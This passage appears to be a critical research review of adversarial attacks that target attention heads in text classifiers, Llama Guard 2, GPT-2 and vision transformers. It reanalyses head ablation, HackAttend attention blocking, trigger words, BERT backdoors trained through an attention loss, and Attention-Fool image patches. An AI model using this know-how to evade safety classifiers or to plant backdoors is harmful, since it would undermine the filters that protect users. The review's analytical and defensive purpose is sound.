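The most important head on clean text is L13H18. Removing it raises the loss by 0.191, more than removing any head in the BERT and RoBERTa classifiers does, and lowers accuracy by 4.0 points, which is only 20 of the 500 test texts. The evidence for the lower-ranked heads is even weaker. Removing the tenth-ranked head changes the number of correctly classified texts by a net of one, and removing the sixth slightly improves accuracy.

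Furniturewala and Zubiaga describe the crucial and complicit heads in this model as fully decoupled, because the top ten lists share no heads. But two lists of ten drawn at random from the model's 1,024 heads would share none about nine times out of ten. The result is good evidence against the close overlap seen on Jigsaw, but it doesn't show that the model separates the two functions. The two groups also partly overlap by layer. The top ten crucial heads are all in layers 7 to 14, as are four of the top ten complicit heads. Of the other six complicit heads, five are in layers 0 and 1 and one is in the last layer.

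The paper also proposes that the most exploitable head is closer to the input in larger models: layer 9 of 12 in BERT, layer 6 of 12 in RoBERTa, and layer 1 of 32 in Llama Guard 2. Three models are too few to support a trend. BERT and RoBERTa have the same number of layers, so depth can't explain the difference between them. Llama Guard 2 is deeper, but it is also a generative model that processes text only from left to right and was trained differently. Any of these differences could matter as much as size.

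Altered texts, like the top heads, don't transfer well between these models. Llama Guard 2 misclassified 1.8% to 3.1% of the texts altered to fool the Jigsaw classifiers and 8.3% to 14.6% of those altered to fool the ToxiGen classifiers, counting only texts it had originally classified correctly. A list of complicit heads from BERT is therefore of little use for attacking Llama Guard 2, even on the same dataset. Attacks can transfer much better between closely related models. Waghela and colleagues report that film reviews altered to fool BERT cut the accuracy of BERT-Large, a bigger version of the same model, from 98.2% to 9.7%.

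### Differences between groups

Furniturewala and Zubiaga also compared recovery across 20 groups mentioned in Jigsaw comments and 13 in ToxiGen. When they removed the top two heads, recovery ranged from 9.8% for ToxiGen texts about Chinese people to 100% for Jigsaw comments about people with intellectual or learning disabilities. They conclude that attacks exploit certain heads for certain communities.

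Some of the extreme figures come from very small samples. The intellectual disability group had fewer than 30 attacked texts, as did the Buddhist, Hindu, bisexual and physical disability groups in Jigsaw. If all 10 texts in a group were corrected, the true correction rate could easily be as low as 75%.

On Jigsaw, differences in class mix are likely to make recovery differ even between large groups. Removing the heads corrects false alarms but almost no evasions, so a group's recovery depends mainly on the share of its attacked texts that were harmless. By the fitted rates for RoBERTa, a group whose attacked comments were 90% harmless would recover 87%, and one whose attacked comments were 50% harmless would recover 48%. This gap would appear even if the attack used the same heads for both groups. Comparing the groups separately on harmless and toxic text would remove this effect.

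Texts about mental and physical disability had some of the lowest recoveries in ToxiGen for both models, while some disability groups in Jigsaw did better than average. Furniturewala and Zubiaga attribute this to different heads handling human-written and machine-written text. The pattern is suggestive, but the two datasets also differ in topic, in how explicit the abuse is and in the share of toxic text, which could also explain it.

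### One head and the letter A

García-Carrasco and colleagues looked for vulnerable heads by measuring what each head added to the right and wrong answers. They removed nothing from the attacked runs, which avoids the unfamiliar states that zeroing can create. Their task is much simpler than judging toxicity, since GPT-2 only has to complete an acronym by supplying the letter "O" after "The Chief Executive Officer (CE".

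The test prompts were built from a public list of 91,000 nouns, using only words and letters that the model reads as single tokens. Resampling ablation identified the crucial heads by replacing each head's output with its output on prompts that had a different third word. The top three were 10.10 (layer 10, head 10), 9.9 and 8.11. Further tests suggested that all three attend to the third word and copy its first letter.

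The next step was to find third words that the model gets wrong. The search keeps a point in embedding space and repeats three operations:

1. Find the real word nearest to the point.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at that word.
3. Move the original point, not the word, in the direction that makes an error more likely.

The search takes the gradient at a real word, so each step is based on an input the model could receive. Keeping the point separate lets small steps add up until a different word becomes the nearest. García-Carrasco and colleagues repeated the search until they had 1,000 prompts with a wrong third letter.

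Words beginning with A were six times more likely to appear among these failures than in the original data, and words beginning with S three times more likely. To see which heads were responsible, they projected each head's output onto the difference between the right letter and the best wrong one:

$$\text{contribution}_h = \big(W_U[\text{right}] - W_U[\text{wrong}]\big)\cdot h,$$

where $h$ is the head's output and $W_U$ holds one vector for each token the model can produce. A negative contribution means that the head favours the wrong letter.

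On the failures with A, where head 10.10 pushed towards Q, the other two copying heads also made negative contributions, though much smaller ones. So the heads that normally supply the right letter now counted against it. Because these contributions are signed and refer to one known correct answer, a general shift between labels can't hide the result as it can for toxicity.

It is less clear that an attack caused the head to behave this way. The search could choose any noun on the list, whether or not it resembled the original word, and changing the third word usually changes the right answer as well. The method is therefore closer to a search for words that GPT-2 handles badly than to an attack that disguises an input. A and S may simply have more such words than other letters.

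The errors with S raise a further doubt, because head 10.10 favoured Q there too. Since it favours the same wrong letter for two unrelated correct letters, it may favour Q on many inputs, including ones the model gets right. Measuring its contribution on ordinary A-words that GPT-2 completes correctly would settle this. If it favoured Q just as strongly on those words, the failures would have to come from weaker support for A elsewhere in the model.

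## Do attacks on text classifiers do more damage when aimed at chosen heads?

Choosing which heads to attack seems to add little to the damage, at least in BERT, while choosing which connections to cut inside each head adds a lot. A direct test has to run the same attack with and without a deliberate choice of heads. Furniturewala and Zubiaga's toxicity study doesn't do this, because they attacked the classifier as a whole and ranked the heads only afterwards. Liong and colleagues come closest with HackAttend, their diagnostic method that blocks attention inside the running model, which an outside user couldn't do.

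### How HackAttend picks its targets

Each entry in a head's attention table is a link from one token to another. For every text that the classifier gets right, HackAttend searches for links to block in five steps:

1. Block all the heads in one layer at a time, and rank the layers by how far the probability of the model's answer falls. Any layer whose removal changes the answer goes to the top.
2. Rank the individual heads in the top layer in the same way.
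3. Take the top head and rank its links by gradient, which estimates how much blocking each link would raise the loss.
4. Block the top 1% of those links and run the model again.
5. If the answer is still right, repeat steps 3 and 4 on the next head. After the last head in the layer, move to the next layer.

The blocking happens just before softmax, so softmax scales up the remaining weights in the row to sum to 1. If a token gives three others weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, blocking the first link leaves weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

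In some heads, the gradients were close to zero for every link, as they would be under softmax saturation. For those heads, HackAttend ranks the links by their attention weights instead.

Steps 1 and 2 apply clean ablation to a single text. HackAttend therefore tests whether the heads that are crucial for a text are also good places to attack it. It ranks the heads separately for each text, so it doesn't produce a list of BERT's most vulnerable heads.

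Liong and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base separately on four tasks. DREAM has multiple-choice questions about dialogues, HellaSWAG involves choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, ReClor tests logical reasoning, and SST-2 is the film-review task.

| Task | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under HackAttend | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREAM | 64.7% | 0.7% | 98.9% |
| HellaSWAG | 39.6% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
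| ReClor | 51.8% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| SST-2 | 93.9% | 67.8% | 27.4% |

### Ranking the heads made almost no difference

Liong and colleagues tested which part of the method mattered by replacing the ranking of heads, the ranking of links, or both with random choices. The next table shows each version's success rate, with the average number of trials per text in brackets. Each trial blocks links in one head, so a complete search of BERT-base takes 144 trials.

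| Heads | Links | DREAM | HellaSWAG | ReClor | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 61.7% (76.4) | 88.4% (39.9) | 77.9% (61.2) | 0.6% (143.4) |
| Ranked by ablation | Random | 64.6% (65.8) | 88.8% (33.5) | 77.6% (47.4) | 0.6% (143.6) |
| Random | Ranked by gradient | 98.9% (20.0) | 99.9% (8.3) | 100.0% (5.5) | 27.3% (124.8) |
| Ranked by ablation | Ranked by gradient | 98.9% (18.6) | 99.9% (8.8) | 100.0% (7.3) | 27.4% (123.6) |

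On DREAM, ranking the links by gradient raised the success rate from 61.7% to 98.9%. Ranking the heads by ablation instead raised it only to 64.6%, and added nothing once the links were ranked by gradient. On the other three tasks, ranking the heads never changed the success rate by more than 0.4 percentage points.

The design of the search makes this result almost inevitable. HackAttend keeps going until the answer flips or it runs out of heads, so every version can try every head. If each head had only a 2% chance of flipping the answer, independently of the others, a search through all 144 would still succeed about 95% of the time in any order, so ranking the heads mostly changes how soon the search succeeds.

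Even on speed, the ranking helped much only when the links were random, as on ReClor, where it cut the average from 61.2 trials to 47.4. With gradient-ranked links, it saved 1.4 trials on DREAM and 1.2 on SST-2, but added 0.5 on HellaSWAG and 1.8 on ReClor.

These counts also seem to leave out the passes used for ranking. Ranking 12 layers takes 12 passes through the model, and ranking the heads in the first layer takes another 12, yet the reported average on ReClor is 7.3. If so, ranking the heads takes far more passes than the one or two it saves.

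Ranking links by attention weight instead of gradient also works well. In a separate test on ReClor, Liong and colleagues again reached 100% this way, though it took 22.8 trials instead of 7.3. Random choice does badly partly because most links in a large table carry little weight.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test would give every method the same small number of heads and compare success rates at that number. For example, a researcher could block links in one, five or ten heads at once, always choosing the links by gradient and blocking the same number of them. The heads could come from four groups:

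- the top of the ablation ranking
- the top of a gradient ranking
- the bottom of the ablation ranking
- a random draw from the same layers as the top-ranked heads

If the choice of heads matters, attacks aimed at a few top-ranked heads should do clearly more damage than attacks aimed at the same number of random heads. The count of model runs should include those used to rank the heads.

Liong and colleagues ran a smaller search, limited to six heads in each of six layers. With these 36 heads, HackAttend still succeeded on 91.2% of DREAM texts, 96.7% of HellaSWAG texts and 99.6% of ReClor texts, but on only 10.2% of SST-2 texts. They didn't repeat this with 36 random heads. On the first three tasks, random heads would probably succeed often too, since the full search with heads in random order needed 20 trials or fewer on average.

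Two findings on large language models suggest including gradient-ranked heads in such a test. Srivastava and Panda found that removing heads can have far less effect than misdirecting their attention. Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (*May I have your Attention?*, 2025) found that very few heads show high gradient sensitivity to the output an attacker wants.

### Why film reviews were harder to flip

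Liong and colleagues suggest that classifiers resisted attack on SST-2 because sentiment analysis depends less on attention than the other tasks do. A few keywords can often show whether a review is positive, whereas answering a question about a dialogue requires connecting distant parts of the text.

Another explanation is the classifiers' accuracy. BERT was right on 93.9% of SST-2 sentences but only 39.6% of HellaSWAG questions, where guessing among the four endings would give 25%. Many of its right answers on HellaSWAG probably had small margins, so almost any disturbance could flip them. The results for random blocking fit this explanation, because its success rate rose as clean accuracy fell, from 0.6% on SST-2 to 61.7% on DREAM, 77.9% on ReClor and 88.4% on HellaSWAG. Testing a weaker SST-2 classifier, or only those HellaSWAG questions that BERT answers confidently, would help to separate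 the two explanations.

The attack also seems to have had a larger budget on the multiple-choice tasks. A typical HellaSWAG input has about 87 tokens, so its attention table has about 7,500 links. BERT processes each of the four endings separately, so 1% of the links across all four tables is about 300. The reported average is 1,222 blocked links, or about 4%. On SST-2 the average is 9.3, much closer to 1% of a single table.

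Budget alone can't explain the gap, though. When Liong and colleagues cut the nominal budget to 0.01%, HackAttend blocked an average of 11.5 links on HellaSWAG and succeeded 92.5% of the time. Blocking a similar number on SST-2 succeeded only 27.4% of the time. At the 0.01% budget, the attack also succeeded 72.7% of the time on DREAM and 84.9% on ReClor.

Successful attacks used the last layer more than any other on every task except SST-2, where they used all layers about equally. Liong and colleagues attribute this to the last layer's role in handling long-range connections and overall context.

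There may be a simpler, mechanical reason. BERT bases its answer on the final vector at the classification token, so in the last layer only that token's row of the attention table can affect the answer. Links in all the other rows have a gradient of exactly zero, so a gradient ranking will concentrate on that row. For a ReClor input of 125 tokens, 1% of the table is 156 links, more than the 125 in the row. For an SST-2 sentence of 25 tokens, 1% is only 6 links, and the row has 25. A fixed percentage of the last layer's table therefore covers a larger share of the row when the text is long, which would produce the observed pattern even if the last layer had no special vulnerability.

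### Ordinary word attacks do similar damage

Attacks that don't target heads can do almost as much damage as HackAttend. Liong and colleagues also tested their classifiers against BERT-ATTACK, from Li and colleagues, and TextFooler, both of which substitute words.

| Task | Clean accuracy | Under HackAttend | Under BERT-ATTACK | Under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREAM | 64.7% | 0.7% | 3.8% | 19.3% |
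| ReClor | 51.8% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.8% |

HackAttend's small advantage is only weak evidence that aiming at heads helps, because HackAttend has much more powerful access to the model. It can edit the model's internal state, while the other two attacks can only change words. Even this access didn't help much on film reviews. HackAttend flipped 27.4% of SST-2 sentences, while BERT-ATTACK flipped about 87% of longer film reviews in Li and colleagues' own tests.

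Liong and colleagues emphasise that HackAttend is efficient. On the first 100 DREAM texts where each attack succeeded, it needed 13.1 queries on average, against 64.3 for BERT-ATTACK and 90.7 for TextFooler. The gap in running time was much smaller: HackAttend took 0.7 seconds, BERT-ATTACK 0.8 and TextFooler 0.9. On SST-2, HackAttend was slower, taking 23.8 seconds per success against 1.0 for BERT-ATTACK.

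### Attacks built from important links

An attacker can also use attention to choose words, and needs no further access to the model once they are chosen. Hao and colleagues did this with their attribution scores, which apply integrated gradients to attention weights. They scored the links between words in 3,000 examples and took the words joined by the highest-scoring links as a trigger of fewer than five tokens, which they could insert into other texts.

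One example came from MNLI, where a model labels a pair of sentences as entailment (the second follows from the first), contradiction or neutral. In a pair that BERT labelled as a contradiction, the strongest links joined "floods" to "ice" and "Iowa" to "Florida". Inserting these four words into other pairs at the same relative positions changed BERT's answer to "contradiction".

Hao and colleagues tested the three highest-scoring triggers for each label on four datasets. MRPC is a dataset for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, and RTE is a smaller entailment dataset with two labels.

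| Dataset | Correct label | Accuracy without trigger | With the best trigger | Average fall over three triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Contradiction | 84.9% | 34.2% | 46.3 points |
| MNLI | Entailment | 82.9% | 0.8% | 81.0 points |
| MNLI | Neutral | 82.0% | 34.8% | 37.5 points |
| SST-2 | Positive | 92.8% | 55.0% | 31.1 points |
| SST-2 | Negative | 91.8% | 72.2% | 17.0 points |
| MRPC | Same meaning | 90.3% | 29.4% | 57.5 points |
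| MRPC | Different meaning | 72.9% | 51.9% | 17.6 points |
| RTE | Entailment | 72.6% | 9.6% | 61.0 points |
| RTE | Not entailment | 65.7% | 59.5% | 4.1 points |

(The last column is recalculated from the three separate results. The published averages differ for two rows. For "not entailment" in RTE, the published 12.3 is the sum of the three falls.)

The three rows with the largest falls are hard to interpret because the trigger can change the correct answer. The most effective trigger against entailment in MNLI was the words "with" and "math", inserted into the second sentence. "A woman is teaching a class" entails "A woman is teaching", but it doesn't entail "A woman is teaching with math". A model that stops answering "entailment" may be responding correctly to the new sentence. The same problem affects the other two rows, RTE and the MRPC pairs whose sentences have the same meaning.

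Hao and colleagues offer a different explanation, that the models rely too heavily on matching words between the two sentences. They report no control that inserts random words of the same kind at the same positions, which would show how much of the fall comes from the particular triggers.

The problem of matching two sentences does not arise with the SST-2 results, and Hao and colleagues excluded obviously emotional words. But the triggers against positive reviews still included "nowhere" and the pair "offers" and "little", which can make a review sound more negative to a person too.

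These triggers also don't test whether particular heads are good targets. Hao and colleagues added up each link's scores over all the heads in a layer, so they selected pairs of words rather than individual heads.

A more recent attack takes its replacement words from inside the model, but again without choosing heads. Dhole (2025), in *Adversarial Lens*, trained a small decoder to translate the output of Llama 3.1 8B's intermediate layers into words, then replaced a word in the input with one of the decoded words. On a task of judging the quality of arguments, accuracy fell from 0.42 to 0.34 when the model worked from a few examples in its prompt, and from 0.60 to 0.57 after fine-tuning. The test set had 75 examples, so these drops amount to about six and two examples.

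Some choices of layer and word position raised accuracy instead, in one case from 0.42 to 0.48. Many of the swaps also made the text ungrammatical. Dhole doesn't compare the swaps with random substitutions, so the results don't show that words from the intermediate layers do extra damage.

### Backdoors trained into random heads

An attacker who can tamper with training can create a vulnerable head instead of having to find one. In a backdoor attack, the attacker trains the classifier to give a chosen answer whenever the input contains a secret trigger and to behave normally on other text.

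Backdoors tend to change attention even when the attacker doesn't aim for this. *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (2022) looked for heads in which most tokens gave their largest attention weight to the same word or punctuation mark, then checked whether inserting the trigger moved that focus to the trigger. Among models trained on IMDB film reviews, 86% of backdoored models and 1% of clean ones had at least one head whose focus moved to the trigger from punctuation or a special token.

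Removing the affected heads only partly disabled the backdoors, even though the removal was unusually severe and blocked part of the residual stream along with the heads' outputs. Across four datasets, it raised accuracy on text containing the trigger by 22 to 32 percentage points. The backdoors had succeeded on 97% to 100% of such text, so the classifiers still misclassified most of it. Heads that visibly respond to a trigger can therefore account for only part of its effect. Removal had the greatest effect in the last three layers, where most of the affected heads were.

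Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Attention-Enhancing Backdoor Attacks Against BERT-based Models*, turned this side effect into a training target. They picked heads at random in every layer and added a term to the training loss that rewards those heads for attending to the trigger:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tal}} = -\frac{1}{nH}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{n}A^{(h)}_{i,t}.$$

Here $H$ is the number of chosen heads, $n$ the number of tokens, and $A^{(h)}_{i,t}$ the attention weight from token $i$ to the trigger $t$ in head $h$. Training averages this term over only the poisoned texts, which contain the trigger, so attention on clean texts can stay normal.

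The extra attention term helped most when the attacker could change little in the training data. In the hardest setting, only 1% of the training texts contained the trigger, and all of them kept their correct labels, so a person checking the labels would find no mistakes. The next table gives attack success rates against BERT in this setting, with and without the attention term.

| Trigger | Sentiment, without | Sentiment, with | Toxicity, without | Toxicity, with |
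|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 21.8% | 100.0% | 12.4% | 100.0% |
| Fixed sentence | 57.6% | 100.0% | 10.0% | 100.0% |
| Writing style | 38.4% | 49.1% | 39.3% | 40.3% |
| Sentence structure | 36.1% | 43.9% | 58.6% | 60.1% |

Clean accuracy barely changed for the rare-word and fixed-sentence triggers. The gains were smaller for the writing-style and sentence-structure triggers, which makes sense because these give a head no single word or phrase to attend to. When the attacker could also change the labels of the poisoned texts, the rare-word backdoor for sentiment already succeeded 99.9% of the time without the attention term, so adding the term could barely raise the success rate.

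Lyu and colleagues tried 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 heads with the rare-word trigger and found that the number made little difference to the attack's success. They picked heads in every layer, so even the smallest setting seems to have covered 24 of BERT's 144 heads. The share of the heads' attention that went to the trigger mattered more, and the attack worked well once the training target for that share passed about 60%.

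Spreading the heads across layers mattered much more than their number. The rare-word backdoor succeeded 100% of the time when Lyu and colleagues applied the attention term to all layers, but between 27% and 81% of the time when they applied it to just one. Layer 8 gave the highest single-layer success rate, and the last layer reached only 49%.

Another backdoor, which edits only the trigger word's embedding, was less successful with an attention term aimed at one layer than without the term. It succeeded 88.5% of the time without it, at most 77.2% with it in one layer, and 99.5% with it in every layer.

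These results show that an attacker can train almost any set of heads to respond to a trigger if the set is spread over all the layers, but not that some heads are better targets than others. To test that, researchers would need to compare the random heads with equal numbers of heads chosen by ablation or gradient, also spread over all the layers. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) extends the attention-based approach to models that predict in-hospital death from clinical notes, and reports that those models keep their accuracy on normal notes.

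Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* that a backdoor trigger made of a whole sentence spreads attention over many tokens, so a search for heads fixed on one word can miss it. They also found that triggers make heads' attention patterns more alike. In a Llama 2 model with a sentence-structure backdoor, the 99th percentile of similarity between pairs of heads rose from 0.89 on clean text to 0.97 on text with the trigger, where 1 means identical patterns.

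Jin and colleagues identify suspect heads by combining this similarity with the absolute gradient score from Michel and colleagues, and they also apply the method to BERT classifiers. Either measure alone would flag harmless heads, because some of these naturally attend in similar ways, and a high gradient score may only mean that the classifier needs the head for its normal task.

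## Do adversarial image patches do more damage when aimed at attention heads?

Aiming a patch at attention heads can make a weak attack on an image classifier much stronger, but it adds little to a strong one. On ViT-B, Lovisotto and colleagues cut robust accuracy from 13.5% to 2.6% by adding an attention term to the attack's loss. On DeiT-B, which has the same architecture but was trained differently, the term lowered robust accuracy only from 36.0% to 33.7%, and other researchers later reached 0% without the term. The best evidence that the term matters comes from an object detector.

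The Attention-Fool attack changes only the pixels inside the patch, so anyone with a copy of the model's weights could carry it out through the input. HackAttend instead edits attention inside the running model.

### Why ordinary attacks neglect the attention weights

In an ordinary patch attack, most of the gradient flows through a head's values rather than its attention weights. Lovisotto and colleagues compared the two parts of the gradient in the first six layers of five ViT and DeiT models, using one photograph. The median ratio of the weight part to the value part in each layer was between 0.027 and 0.066, so the weight part was typically about 20 times smaller. PGD therefore optimizes the patch mainly through its values, as if the weights were nearly constant. The weights may still be able to change a lot, as with the saturated head discussed earlier.

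The imbalance is smaller near the output. Over 100 photographs, the median ratio in ViT-B was below 0.1 in layers 1 to 11 (counting from 1) but 0.25 in layer 12. In ViT-S, a smaller model, it reached 0.47 in layer 12. Lovisotto and colleagues link larger ratios in late layers to more effective patches, because ViT models tend to have larger ratios and lower robust accuracy than DeiT models. The link is loose, since DeiT-B has a larger ratio than ViT-B in layers 10 and 11 but is much harder to attack.

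### What makes a head easy to capture

An attacker captures a head by making most tokens attend to the patch. To find out when this is easy, Lovisotto and colleagues built an artificial head with random token vectors whose components had mean $\mu$ and variance 1. The query matrix multiplied each vector by $-w$ and the key matrix by $w$. The attacker could shift each component of one token by at most $\varepsilon$, and succeeded if at least 95% of the queries gave that token an attention weight of 0.99 or more.

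A smaller shift was enough when the query and key weights were larger, when the vectors had more dimensions, and when the mean was further from zero. A short calculation shows why. The average query is $-w\mu$ in each of the $d$ dimensions. Lowering the token by $\varepsilon$ lowers its key by $w\varepsilon$ in each dimension, so its average score rises by

$$\frac{d\,(w\mu)(w\varepsilon)}{\sqrt d} = w^2\mu\,\varepsilon\sqrt d.$$

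With $w=\mu=1$, $d=64$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the score rises by 4. If $w$ doubles, the score rises by 16 instead. After softmax, the first rise multiplies the token's weight relative to the others by about 55, and the second by almost nine million.

A mean far from zero separates the queries from the keys, so all the queries lie in roughly the same direction from the patch's key, and one shift in that direction brings the key closer to all of them. If the mean is zero, queries and keys are mixed together, and moving the key towards some queries moves it away from others.

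Trained image transformers seem to meet these conditions. Their vectors have many dimensions, and their normalisation layers can leave the inputs off-centre. Training also produces large query and key weights. Lovisotto and colleagues measured the largest singular value of the product of the query and key matrices, which is the most it can stretch a vector. In the first layer, this value was 0.80 before training, 61 in trained ViT-B and 175 in trained DeiT-B.

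However, large weights don't predict which model is easier to attack. DeiT-B has a larger singular value than ViT-B in all six layers measured, but Attention-Fool does far more damage to ViT-B. These values also can't rank heads, because there is only one per layer. A researcher could calculate the singular value for each head from the model's weights alone and test whether it predicts which heads a patch can capture.

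### From one head to all of them

The single-head objective is the one given earlier: raise the average score, before softmax, that the tokens give to the patch. Because the most vulnerable head isn't known beforehand, Lovisotto and colleagues combine the objectives for every head $h$ in every layer $l$ with a smooth maximum:

$$\mathcal{L}_{kq} = \log \sum_{l}\sum_{h} e^{\mathcal{L}^{hl}_{kq}}.$$

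A smooth maximum gives the most weight to the heads where the patch already scores highest, but still gives some to the rest. If the patch's average score is 0.2 in one head and 0.6 in another, the first head gets 40% of the weight and the second gets 60%. A plain mean would weight the two heads equally, and a hard maximum would give all the weight to the second.

Heads differ in the scale of their scores, so Lovisotto and colleagues first divide each head's queries and keys by their average length. Without this step, adding the attention term weakened the attack, raising ViT-B's robust accuracy from 13.5% to 81.7%, close to its clean accuracy of 85.0%.

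A second version of the objective raises only the score that the class token gives to the patch, because the classifier uses that token to make its prediction. This version was usually stronger. The next table gives its results on 1,000 photographs with the corner patch described earlier. The models marked 384 take larger images, so the patch covers 0.17% of the image instead of 0.5%. ViT-T and DeiT-T are the smallest versions of ViT and DeiT. With momentum, each step follows a running average of recent gradients instead of only the latest one.

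| Model | Clean accuracy | Ordinary PGD | With attention term | PGD with momentum | Momentum and attention term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 73.5% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 13.5% | 2.6% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B-384 | 86.4% | 31.2% | 13.0% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-T | 69.4% | 19.8% | 11.7% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 36.0% | 33.7% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| DeiT-B-384 | 82.0% | 58.8% | 57.2% | 41.7% | 40.6% |

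Adding momentum alone helped the attack about as much as adding the attention term on the two ViT-B models, and much more on all three DeiT models. With momentum already in use, the attention term still helped a lot on ViT-B-384, but on DeiT-B-384 it flipped only 11 more images net.

Sometimes the attention term didn't help. On ViT-T, the ordinary attack was already so effective that there was almost nothing to gain. The all-token version weakened the momentum attack on DeiT-B, raising robust accuracy from 16.8% to 19.3%. With the patch in the centre of the image, the class-token version raised DeiT-B-384's robust accuracy from 42.3% to 45.9%. Results were also mixed for targeted attacks, which aim for one particular wrong label. On ViT-B, the class-token version lowered the success rate from 30.0% to 19.5% without momentum and changed almost nothing with it. Lovisotto and colleagues suggest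 that a targeted attack may need a different balance between the two parts of the loss.

### A better ordinary attack

The remaining advantage on DeiT-B disappeared when Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, attacked the same model with a patch of the same size in the same corner. They used PGD with an adaptive step size to maximise the margin by which a wrong label beats the right one. Robust accuracy fell to 0%, compared with 13.1% for Attention-Fool. The attention term therefore isn't needed to bring this model's robust accuracy down to 0%, and its gains elsewhere may partly reflect weaknesses in the optimiser.

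An attack can draw a model's attention to a patch without targeting attention directly. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) optimised patches for 10,000 steps on the ordinary loss. One patch fooled DeiT-small on 61.5% of images, compared with 30.6% for a convolutional network of similar size and training. Attention rollout maps showed attention shifting to the patch. When they instead applied noise, blur or other natural corruptions to patches, the model tended to attend to them less, so an unusual appearance alone doesn't attract attention.

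These maps don't establish that the shift in attention caused the errors, because a patch can also send harmful values through the same heads. Researchers could test this by running the model on each attacked image with the attention weights from its clean version, then counting how many predictions become correct again.

### Before or after softmax

*Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) raises the attention weights instead of the scores that produce them. It adds up the weights that all tokens give to the patch, over all heads in a layer. Because a softmax produces these weights, saturation weakens the gradient when the patch has very little attention, which is when the attack most needs to raise that attention.

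Targeting attention made the attack slightly stronger. On DeiT-B, with one patch per image, robust accuracy was 22.1% with the ordinary loss and 19.0% with the attention term. To get this gain, Fu and colleagues had to adjust the update whenever the attention gradient conflicted with the gradient of the ordinary loss. Simply adding the two losses left robust accuracy at 63.5%, a much weaker attack than using the ordinary loss alone.

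They also placed the patch at the position that received the most attention in layer 5. With the ordinary loss, this brought DeiT-B's robust accuracy to 22.1%, compared with 24.8% for a random position.

Lovisotto and colleagues tested the Patch-Fool loss with their own optimiser, momentum and fixed patch position. The loss lowered robust accuracy to 17.5% on ViT-B and 52.9% on DeiT-B, while the same optimiser without an attention term lowered it further, to 3.1% and 16.8%. This tests only the loss, not the full Patch-Fool attack, but it supports targeting attention before softmax.

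A recent attack on object detectors gives a cleaner comparison because its two versions differ only in where they measure attention. In *Corrupting Attention*, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) altered every pixel slightly to spread attention evenly over the image. The detector's mean average precision (mAP), a score out of 100 for finding and labelling objects, fell from 42.1 to 0.97 when the attack worked on the attention scores before softmax, and to 7.96 when it worked on the weights after softmax.

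### When attention alone is enough

That detector was DETR, which passes an image through a convolutional network, then a transformer encoder and decoder. In 2022, Lovisotto and colleagues attacked DETR with patches meant to make it miss objects elsewhere in the image. They targeted only the first encoder layer because they suspected that large outputs from the convolutional network made that layer fragile.

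The next table gives mAP on 100 images for two of the four versions tested, one with a 50-layer convolutional network and the other with a 101-layer network. Lower scores mean more damage.

| Version and patch width | Clean | Attack on the output | Attack on attention only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 layers, 64 pixels | 53.0 | 34.9 | 29.5 | 21.0 |
| 50 layers, 48 pixels | 53.0 | 42.1 | 42.2 | 34.9 |
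| 101 layers, 64 pixels | 54.4 | 31.8 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 101 layers, 48 pixels | 54.4 | 37.9 | 12.9 | 9.8 |

Attacking attention alone did more damage than attacking the output in 9 of the 12 combinations of model and patch size. Combining the two always did more damage than attacking the output alone.

Lovisotto and colleagues also traced the damage to one encoder token among at least 625. They ran DETR on the patched image but replaced the targeted token with its version from the clean image. For the 101-layer version of DETR with the larger patch, this raised the score under the combined attack from 2.1 to 48.9, but under the ordinary attack only from 31.8 to 33.4. The attention term therefore made the attack act through that token. Restoring the token repairs both its key and its value in every head, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of either one or of any single head.

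Jayasundara and colleagues found that their whole-image attack worked best when aimed at a different layer. Aiming at the sixth and last encoder layer lowered DETR's score to 0.97, compared with 3.60 for the first layer and 7.36 for the third. Aiming at all six layers did no better than aiming at the last. With the same budget, the strongest earlier attack on the detector's output lowered the score only to 4.1. On six newer detectors, attacked with the same goal of spreading attention evenly, their attack's advantage ranged from none to about 3 points.

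Jayasundara and colleagues' results don't isolate attention as the cause of the damage. Changing the pixels to flatten the attention scores also changes the features from which the model computes its values. Three other goals, such as reversing the order of the scores or shuffling them, also brought DETR below 3 points. Jayasundara and colleagues conclude that attention is the weak point, but these different goals would also all succeed if each badly damaged the features. They didn't run a repair experiment like the one with the restored token.

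### One head, one layer or all of them

For classifiers, the closest thing to an attack on single heads is a comparison of ways to combine heads. The table shows robust accuracy for each method, with momentum and the all-token objective.

| How the attack combines heads | ViT-B | ViT-B-384 | DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attention term | 3.1% | 13.2% | 16.8% |
| Smooth maximum over heads and layers | 0.1% | 2.5% | 19.3% |
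| Mean over heads and layers | 0.1% | 3.5% | 17.5% |
| Hard maximum over heads, smooth over layers | 3.3% | 5.8% | 36.6% |
| Hard maximum over heads and layers | 45.5% | 59.7% | 58.5% |

The mean did about as well as the smooth maximum, so there is little evidence that the attack benefits from concentrating on a few heads. The two methods may push on the heads in much the same way once the scores are put on a common scale. The hard maximum, whose attention term targets only one head at each step, did worse than using no attention term.

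Some individual heads may still be good targets. The hard maximum selects the head where the patch already has the highest score, which isn't necessarily the head whose capture would most change the label. It may also switch heads from step to step. On DETR, the attack worked well when Lovisotto and colleagues used a hard maximum over the heads of the first encoder layer, but they don't report which heads it selected.

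Targeting one layer at a time gave no consistent answer either:

| Target | ViT-T | ViT-B | DeiT-T | DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attention term | 0.0% | 3.1% | 1.5% | 16.8% |
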